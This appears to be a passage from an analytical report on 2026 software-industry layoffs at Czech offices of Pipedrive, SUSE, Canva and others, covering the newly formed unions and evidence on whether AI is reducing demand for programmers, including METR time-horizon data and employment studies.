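Pipedrive, which began in Estonia, sells software that small businesses use to manage their sales. In a letter to staff, chief executive Paulo Cunha said the company would have fewer teams, management layers and locations, and would speak to each employee within two days about whether their job was at risk. Daily Baltic's *Pipedrive plans sweeping cuts and fewer offices* (2026) reported the letter on 29 October, citing the Estonian broadcaster ERR. Ten days later the Czech employees had a union, founded "in record time" according to a Lupa.cz headline, whereas at Mews 111 days passed between the announcement of the layoffs and that of the union.

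At Mews, Valtr said that one employee with AI can do the work of several. Cunha instead wrote that small businesses increasingly ask AI for recommendations, which reduces the free web traffic that had driven Pipedrive's growth, while paid traffic is becoming more expensive. Customers also expect software to record data and complete some tasks for them. Pipedrive had already cut its operating costs significantly, but Cunha said this was not enough.

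In this account, AI threatens jobs by weakening the company's sales, and would do so even if no AI agent could replace a Pipedrive programmer. ERR News' *Portal* describes an earlier round of just over 140 layoffs, which the company's technology chief blamed on the economy.

#### Did Pipedrive cut 75% of its staff?

The ICT Union wrote on 8 November that, "according to some sources", Pipedrive was letting go of 75% of its employees. Sixteen days later, Daily Baltic's *Pipedrive to lay off 236 employees in Estonia* (2026) gave more detailed figures. The table adds an estimate for the remaining offices, calculated by subtracting the known headcounts from a total of 800.

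| Location | Employees | Jobs lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Estonia | 380 | 236 |
| Lisbon | 220 | 220, if nobody transfers |
| Prague | About 40 | About 40, if nobody transfers |
| Berlin and elsewhere | About 160 | Not published |
| Whole group | About 800 | About 496, plus the unpublished cuts |

The known cuts come to about 62% of the group. To reach the union's 75%, Pipedrive would have to dismiss about 104 of the remaining 160 people, or 65%. That is slightly more than the 62% it is cutting in Estonia, so the union's figure is plausible. It is unconfirmed because Pipedrive has published no number for Berlin, where the cuts will affect developers, and some people in Lisbon or Prague may accept a transfer.

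Matějková (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Propouštění ve velkých technologických korporacích dopadá i na české „ajťáky“*, that Pipedrive will close its Prague branch completely.

#### What can the union still obtain?

The union has almost no chance of keeping the office open. Cunha wants most core teams to work from the same offices, and a branch of 40 people in one country cannot easily change a plan for the whole group. A strike would also put less pressure on Pipedrive because it is about to stop the work anyway, though it may need its Prague staff for a few more weeks to hand over what they know.

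Employees at Pipedrive would also have little time to bargain. If the company opened formal talks on 9 November, the first working day after the union's announcement, and the rules on collective redundancies applied, the first employees could receive notice on 9 December and their jobs could end on 9 February 2027. Bargaining at Microsoft took eight to nine months, so a short agreement on the terms of departure would be more realistic at Pipedrive than a full collective agreement.

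Severance is the obvious subject for negotiation. If all 40 people earned the average pay of a senior developer in the StartupJobs survey, three extra months' pay for each would cost Pipedrive about 12.6 million crowns, or $600,000. The real cost would probably be lower, since some of them must earn less. Pipedrive might pay that to get an orderly closure, in which employees finish their work and sign agreements instead of going to court.

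The union could also negotiate over leaving dates, time off for job interviews and offers of work at other offices. Transfers would suit only some people, but an employee who wants to move to Tallinn would benefit from knowing which jobs are open before signing anything.

Employees also need information, which the union can provide even if Pipedrive concedes nothing. During the Monster insolvency, the union at the Czech branch told employees how to claim unpaid wages from the state guarantee fund, when they could resign immediately and how to stay employed until the final court ruling. Pipedrive is not known to be insolvent, so its employees have less reason to fear losing their last wages. They still have to decide whether to sign an agreement or wait for notice, and they can now compare their offers.

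When the office closes, the ICT Union will lose its tenth organised workplace only months after gaining it, leaving nine unless employees elsewhere start another branch. Members at the office can stay in the union and take their experience to their next employers.

### SUSE: a union that was there first

SUSE, a German company that develops the Linux operating system and related software, offers a better test of what a union can do, because its Czech employees had announced their union in April, about six months before the layoffs. Sedlák describes the Czech branch in Prague as one of SUSE's two most significant, with developers, server administrators, salespeople and managers, in *V Česku propouští další velká softwarová společnost*.

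SUSE made the cuts in two steps. In September it offered employees with more than ten years' service the chance to leave voluntarily or retire early. CNews' *Знаменитая Linux-компания, пережившая IPO и приватизацию, предлагает самым опытным работникам уволиться* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it was bringing its structure into line with long-term strategic priorities. Few people in Czechia accepted the offer, according to Sedlák.

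On 2 November SUSE's chief executive, Dirk-Peter van Leeuwen, told staff that the company would cut about 10% of its workforce. He wrote that automation and AI were "fundamentally shifting how software companies operate" and that SUSE needed some existing roles much less than before. *SUSE to cut about 10% of its workforce, citing AI and automation* (Stan, 2026) puts the cuts at around 190 jobs, based on a workforce of just over 1,900. Sedlák estimates that SUSE has about 2,400 employees, which would mean up to 240 job cuts.

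Sedlák counted 14 people leaving the Czech branch, 13 of them involuntarily. The 14 made up just under 8% of its 181 employees, slightly less than the global share. He wrote that this was the number "for now", so it may have risen since.

#### The complaint about consultation

The SUSE union told Lupa.cz that the company had not met all the requirements of the Labour Code, particularly on consultation, and declined to say more. The accusation is serious because consultation is the main right a Czech union has when an employer cuts jobs.

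SUSE's timetable is one possible explanation. The company planned to tell affected employees by 4 November. Employee representatives were to be nominated a day later, and one-to-one meetings were to take place the week after. If SUSE followed the same order in Prague, the union may have joined the discussion after the company had chosen whom to dismiss.

But SUSE could have kept to this timetable and still consulted the union before giving notice, as Czech law requires, because telling people that their jobs are at risk is not the same as giving them notice. The plan also covered the whole group, and SUSE may have treated Czechia differently. The union may have objected to something else, such as a lack of talks about the reorganisation itself.

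SUSE does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly. Stan found no statement about the cuts on the company's newsroom page, and Sedlák quotes no reply. Even if the union is right, the dismissals would normally remain valid. The union could still ask the labour inspectorate to investigate, or use the complaint to press for earlier warning of future cuts.

#### A company for sale?

Sedlák suspects that the cuts have more to do with a planned sale. SUSE belongs to the Swedish private equity firm EQT, which has been looking for a buyer, and Lupa.cz's sources link the layoffs to making the company more attractive. Stan notes that Reuters reported in March that EQT was considering a sale. A buyer will usually pay more for a company with lower costs, whether the savings come from AI or from the remaining staff working harder.

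EQT's growth fund also invested in Mews. That gives employees at the two companies a reason to share information, but there is no evidence that EQT asked for layoffs at either.

Van Leeuwen's memo is consistent with both explanations. He wrote that SUSE's present structure and cost base would not carry it forward, and that modern tools let teams work faster with less overhead. The union has the same right to consultation either way, but the true reason affects what it can usefully propose. Retraining might save a job that AI has changed, but it will help much less if EQT wants a smaller wage bill before a sale.

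### Canva: better terms without a union

On 4 November, Canva, an Australian maker of design software, announced a restructuring that affects 1,271 people, or 22% of its staff. This number includes people who will change roles or be asked to move (Stan, 2026, *The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history*). Canva has not said how many will lose their jobs.

The cuts were much deeper in Prague. Sedlák reports that the vast majority of about 50 employees received notice and that the development centre is effectively closing. Canva acquired the centre's original team in 2021, when it bought Smartmockups, a Czech start-up from Liberec. It now wants Sydney to be the main base for more of its product teams.

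Canva's chief executive, Melanie Perkins, said that growth had slowed for the first time in a decade and that new technology was changing what people expect from the company's products. In August, Canva had lowered its 2026 revenue growth forecast from 30% to 20%. Like Mews, it is merging specialist roles into broader ones and removing layers of management. Sedlák adds that Canva needs money for its own AI tools.

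The ICT Union has not announced a branch at Canva, and Sedlák mentions none in his article, although he refers to unions at other companies. Some employees may have joined the ICT Union individually or begun to organise without announcing it, but a workplace union with a public role in the layoffs would probably have made the news, as the one at Pipedrive did.

Canva nevertheless made the employees an offer that a union would be pleased to win. It promised everyone leaving at least six months' salary, wherever they work. They can also keep their laptops and apply for $10,000 grants to start their own ventures.

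However, the six months' pay includes statutory entitlements, so how much employees in Prague gain depends on which entitlements Canva counts. Someone with more than two years' service is already entitled to three months' severance pay, so Canva would be adding three months. If it also counts wages for the two-month notice period, it is adding only one.

Sedlák also writes that the dismissed employees have only a few days to leave. Given the notice period, this probably refers to their last day at work or to departures by agreement. Employees need to understand the difference before they sign, and Canva has no workplace union to explain it to them. There is no evidence that Canva broke the law.

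### Other companies without a new union

Large cuts often don't lead to a union. Lupa.cz's *ProductBoard* reports that Productboard, another Czech start-up valued at more than a billion dollars, dismissed over 30% of its staff in April 2026. Its founder, Hubert Palán, said it was becoming an "AI-only" organisation. Three months later, Mews cut half as large a share of its staff for much the same reason. The ICT Union had not announced a branch at Productboard more than seven months after the cuts there.

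Productboard is the closest match to Mews, and it weakens the idea that AI-related layoffs are enough to produce a union. Perhaps the employees most willing to organise had left, those who remained trusted Palán's promise of one cut instead of "slow bleeding", or nobody took the first step.

JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers and has been based in Prague since 2002, began its cuts with voluntary departures. Sedlák, in *Ruský softwarový fenomén s centrálou v Praze propouští kvůli AI*, reports that employees who leave get half a year's pay, or up to a full year's if they have served longer. He mentions no union. JetBrains made its first loss last year after years of large profits, partly because AI agents reduce the need for its traditional products, but it can evidently still afford generous terms. Sedlák warns that such offers typically come before compulsory layoffs.

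If the forecast of more unions is right, SAP is an obvious candidate for one. The German software company is preparing to cut at least 10,000 jobs, about 9% of its workforce, according to Matějková. e15's *Německý technologický gigant chystá kvůli AI zrušit nejméně deset tisíc pracovních míst* reports that SAP has about 4,000 employees in Czechia. If SAP spread the cuts evenly, about 360 people there would lose their jobs, more than three times as many as at Pipedrive, SUSE and Canva combined. The ICT Union has not announced a branch at SAP either.

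Some dismissed developers may prefer to look for work elsewhere. FTMO plans to open 300 jobs in Czechia over fourteen months, 200 of them technical. Sedlák quotes its co-founder, Marek Vašíček, as saying the company has more ideas than people to build them. While a few employers are hiring on that scale, a programmer with a good severance offer may see little point in spending those months on a union.

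### Did having a union make a difference?

The table compares the companies with the most detailed reports. It covers only what had become public by early December.

| Company | Union in Czechia | Cut worldwide | Cut in Czechia | Main reason given | What departing employees obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mews | Announced 111 days after the cuts | 15% | Not published | AI lets one person do several jobs | No terms published |
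| Pipedrive | Announced ten days after the reported letter | About 62%, plus unpublished cuts | Whole office, about 40 people | Changing customers and a simpler organisation | No terms published |
| SUSE | Announced six months before the cuts | About 10% | 14 of 181 people | AI and automation | No terms published |
| Canva | None announced | 22% affected, including transfers | Most of about 50 people | Slower growth and new technology | At least six months' salary, including legal entitlements |
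| JetBrains | None announced | Not published | Not published | AI is changing software development | Six months' to a year's pay for volunteers |

The table is not evidence that employees do better without a union. The two best offers in it came from Canva and JetBrains, where no union is known. Canva published its terms and Lupa.cz's sources revealed those at JetBrains, but the terms at the other three companies remain private, so SUSE may have paid just as much. Canva also made the same minimum offer in every country, so the absence of a union in Prague did not produce it.

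The role of each office explains the size of the cuts better than the unions do. SUSE's branch lost a smaller share of staff than Canva's or Pipedrive's, which could suggest that its union saved jobs, but Prague is also home to one of SUSE's main branches. Canva and Pipedrive had small outposts there and wanted to concentrate their teams elsewhere. At Pipedrive the union formed after Cunha had announced the cuts, so it could not have influenced that decision.

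Employees are also more likely to organise where they expect trouble. Because unions tend to appear just before or after layoffs, a simple comparison could make them look harmful even with a hundred companies. With five companies, one unusually rich employer or one office closure can reverse the result.

Pipedrive may eventually allow a fairer comparison, because it is closing its Lisbon and Prague offices under the same plan. If its payments to employees exceed the legal minimum by more in Czechia than in Portugal, the union may deserve some of the credit. That would depend on whether the Lisbon employees had their own representatives, and whether Pipedrive raised its Prague offer after talks with the union or had intended to pay that much from the start.

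## Is AI reducing the demand for programmers?

AI is probably reducing the demand for young programmers, but the evidence does not yet show that companies need fewer programmers overall. One company might use AI to write twice as much code and keep all its programmers, while another might blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. Whether AI can do programmers' tasks is therefore a separate question from whether companies then employ fewer programmers, and from whether AI caused a particular layoff.

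### Which tasks can AI do?

The best-known measure of what AI can do in software is the time horizon, published by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert. METR works it out in four steps:

1. People with the relevant expertise do a set of tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them.
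2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, measured by how long the tasks take people, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) gives the same rate in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

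A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a programmer about three and a half working days, so the figure does not mean that it can replace a programmer for that long. An employer who cannot quickly tell which attempts failed still needs someone to check all of the work. METR also calculates a shorter horizon, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, and this is closer to what an employer would want to know.

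The exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, since some of those times are based on only a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

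The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Progress since March 2025 has come from the harder part of the scale, so this correction does little to diminish it.

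A more serious problem for employers is that computers can't check the answers in much of a programmer's work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Opus 5.5 do come close to METR's standard, which models clearly missed a year ago. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original tasks.

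In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure that gap. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a different index of AI ability, so the ratios are rough. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a company deciding how many programmers it needs.

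### Does faster coding produce more software?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company that makes customer support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before merging. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

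AI accounts for only part of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at April 2026 levels of use. Other methods gave an average gain since adoption of 14% to 42%. The company paid for AI tools without limits and had many new projects, so most companies should expect smaller gains.

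Developers seem to have done more work rather than just splitting it into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The gain was 44% in newer code and 12% in code begun before 2022, though the smaller gain may have been due to chance. Mews was founded in 2012 and has bought fourteen companies, so it probably has plenty of old code.

Managers gained the most, at about 86%, apparently because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. This complicates the case for dismissing managers, since some of them might do well as the "product builders" Mews wants.

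Because there was more code to check, each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and the company coped mainly by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but He and colleagues point out that this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

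They did not study employment, but their figures imply that about one and a half times as many people were submitting code as before, since total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level while the number per active developer roughly doubled. Some of these people may have been managers who had started coding again. Still, the company did not cut its number of developers in half when output per developer doubled.

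In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the extra code through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

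| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a release, which limits how quickly a team can release software. Suppose a feature takes ten days, four of which are spent writing code. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the feature still takes 6.4 days, so the team can deliver about 56% more features.

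Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. Developers were launching more new products, but total use of new products in their first three months had not increased. The products may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The researchers did not cover software sold to businesses, which is what Mews makes, and relied mostly on public projects.

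### Why more code need not mean fewer jobs

Whether a company needs fewer programmers depends on how much more software its customers buy when the price falls. A hypothetical company has 100 programmers, who each cost $60,000 a year and build six features a year. It sells all 600 features, which cost $10,000 each to make. AI then lets each programmer build nine features a year. The cost of a feature falls by a third, to about $6,700, and the company cuts its price by the same proportion.

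| Features customers now buy | Increase in demand | Programmers needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | None | 67 |
| 750 | 25% | 83 |
| 900 | 50% | 100 |
| 1,200 | 100% | 133 |

If demand rises by 50%, as much as the programmers' productivity, the company keeps all 100 of them and customers spend the same total as before. If customers spend more than that, the company hires, and if they spend less, it needs fewer programmers. The Prague company FTMO, which is hiring because of AI, evidently expects demand to grow more than productivity, as it does near the bottom of the table. Mews has acted as if it were nearer the top, where demand grows less than productivity.

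The cost of AI tools could weaken the effect. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on its main tool had reached $856 per developer per month by April 2026. Adding that to the example raises the cost of a feature to about $7,800 and cuts the saving from 33% to 22%. A company may also keep the saving as profit, which would give customers no reason to buy more.

French employers seem to expect something like this. Genre and Parpais, of the Banque de France, report on a survey of some 7,000 companies in early 2026. The companies expected higher productivity and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices. The survey covered many industries, though, and competition may force software companies to cut prices even if they don't plan to.

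A company can also grow by taking customers from its rivals. If Mews used AI to win hotels from a competitor, it might hire programmers while the competitor dismissed them. Total demand for programmers could then fall even while the most successful companies expanded, so hiring at one company is weak evidence about the whole profession. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury, concludes that the net effect of AI replacing workers and raising demand for them is still uncertain.

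### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed employment figures come from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of companies. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far AI could take over their tasks.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

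The 19% figure covers all exposed jobs, including customer service and clerical work, not just programming, and the pattern hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations. Young programmers are part of the trend, but the figure does not show whether they have fared better or worse than young people in other exposed jobs. For a while, young programmers' pay grew slightly faster than that of older developers, possibly because companies had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

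The study does not show mass layoffs either. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample. The gap among young people opened because companies hired fewer of them into exposed jobs. Those who already had such jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Czech technology companies have likewise mostly frozen hiring.

The link to AI is plausible but unproven. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users of the AI model Claude mainly hand over whole tasks, with no similar decline where they mainly use it as an aid. But jobs exposed to AI tend to require a degree, and allowing for education halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed jobs, from 18 percentage points to 9. This might be because something else is hurting young graduates, or because AI is best at what people learn at university,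 in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

The ADP sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs grew by 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in a national survey. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

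#### Do other countries show the same pattern?

The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount. In Sweden, young people are also finding it harder to get jobs in exposed fields while employment of older workers rises, according to Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026). But the researchers attribute the overall fall in job adverts mostly to the weak economy.

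Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe. Researchers there used three methods and found no evidence that young workers were particularly vulnerable, as Norwegian SciTech News reported in *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

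None of these results is about programmers alone. They also conflict less than they seem to, because hiring responds much sooner than headcount. If a company with 100 employees normally hires ten people a year and loses ten, cutting hiring by a fifth will shrink it by only two people in a year. Applicants would notice long before employment figures showed the change. The French combination of fewer young recruits and a stable headcount is what one would expect early on.

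The choice of comparison also matters because hiring rates in the United States have fallen since 2022 both in jobs exposed to AI and in less exposed ones, much as in Canada. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an additional decline in exposed jobs. A study designed to detect only a large fall in hiring due to AI could easily miss an effect concentrated among people in their early twenties, who make up less than a tenth of the American sample.

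The Norwegian result is harder to dismiss, since heavy use of AI should make any effect easier to find. Perhaps Norwegian employers use AI more to help workers than to replace them, or the effect takes longer to appear there. Or something specific to the American economy, rather than AI, may account for much of the 19%.

### Did AI cause the layoffs that companies blame on it?

Counts of AI layoffs usually start with what employers say. In the United States, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up announced job cuts each month and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. This method is quick, but the total rises when companies exaggerate the role of AI, and it leaves out companies that quietly stop hiring.

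The total also depends on what counts as an AI layoff. The table applies three rules to four technology companies that cut jobs in 2026, using their worldwide numbers.

| Which cuts count | Companies | Jobs |
|---|---|---:|
| AI has made existing roles less necessary | Mews, SUSE | About 390 |
| Also cuts that help pay for AI | Atlassian added | About 1,990 |
| Also cuts because AI has changed how customers find the product | Pipedrive added | About 2,490 |

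The number of AI-related job losses is more than six times as high under the widest definition as under the narrowest. Everyone counted lost their job for a reason that involved AI, but only the first definition is limited to people whose work AI now does.

#### Evidence of AI washing

Employers have a motive for AI washing, because investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak sales or earlier mistakes. SUSE is one suspected case, since its owner has been looking for a buyer. The American payroll data also give the sceptics some support. Departures from exposed jobs have become rarer, whereas one would expect them to rise if AI were forcing out large numbers of people. But the figures combine dismissals with resignations, and fewer people resign in a poor job market, which can hide a rise in layoffs.

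There is also evidence that some AI layoffs are genuine. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and others that found signs of higher layoff rates among university-educated Californians in jobs exposed to AI. DG Trésor notes that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, two of the most exposed industries. One would expect this if AI were replacing people, but these are also the industries where employers could most convincingly use AI as an excuse for layoffs.

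The productivity figures make Mews's explanation more believable, even though its trial of AI was short. In a study by He and colleagues, developers' output was about 55% higher six months after they started using AI. By July, Mews had been pushing its staff to use AI for at least six months. Its managers would have found even half that gain hard to overlook, but they would still have had to decide whether to cut jobs or build more.

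#### Overhiring and interest rates

Many technology companies may have been correcting for their heavy hiring during the pandemic, but a return to normal explains less than half of the fall in young Americans' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI. Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment in these jobs rose by about 13 percentage points up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30, ending about 17 points below where it started.

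Overhiring could explain more of the pattern among programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the pattern remains when technology companies are excluded, so overhiring in technology cannot have produced all of it. But their test does not show why technology companies cut jobs. A software company that doubled its staff in 2021 might have had too many programmers in 2026 even without ChatGPT.

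Interest rates are another possible explanation, which economists at Google proposed for the first version of the Stanford findings (Fortune, 2026). American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and investment in companies whose profits lie years ahead less attractive, so these companies hire fewer people.

When the researchers adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, their estimate for young workers barely changed. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect on software companies. Interest rates seem unlikely to explain the whole trend, but they could plausibly explain some layoffs at companies that depend on investors.

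#### The cost of AI

AI can also lead to layoffs because it is expensive. The $856 a month per developer that He and colleagues recorded was up from $42 nine months earlier. If a Czech company spent that much on each senior developer and paid them the average in the StartupJobs survey, the tools would cost about 17% of their pay. A team of 100 would have to lose about 15 people to cover the cost of tools for the other 85. Each layoff would save somewhat more than the person's pay because employers also pay social contributions.

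Layoffs made to pay for AI tools would be a consequence of AI even if the tools did none of the departing developers' work. Atlassian came close to giving this reason in March. Mews has not published what it spends on AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the July savings went to the tools.
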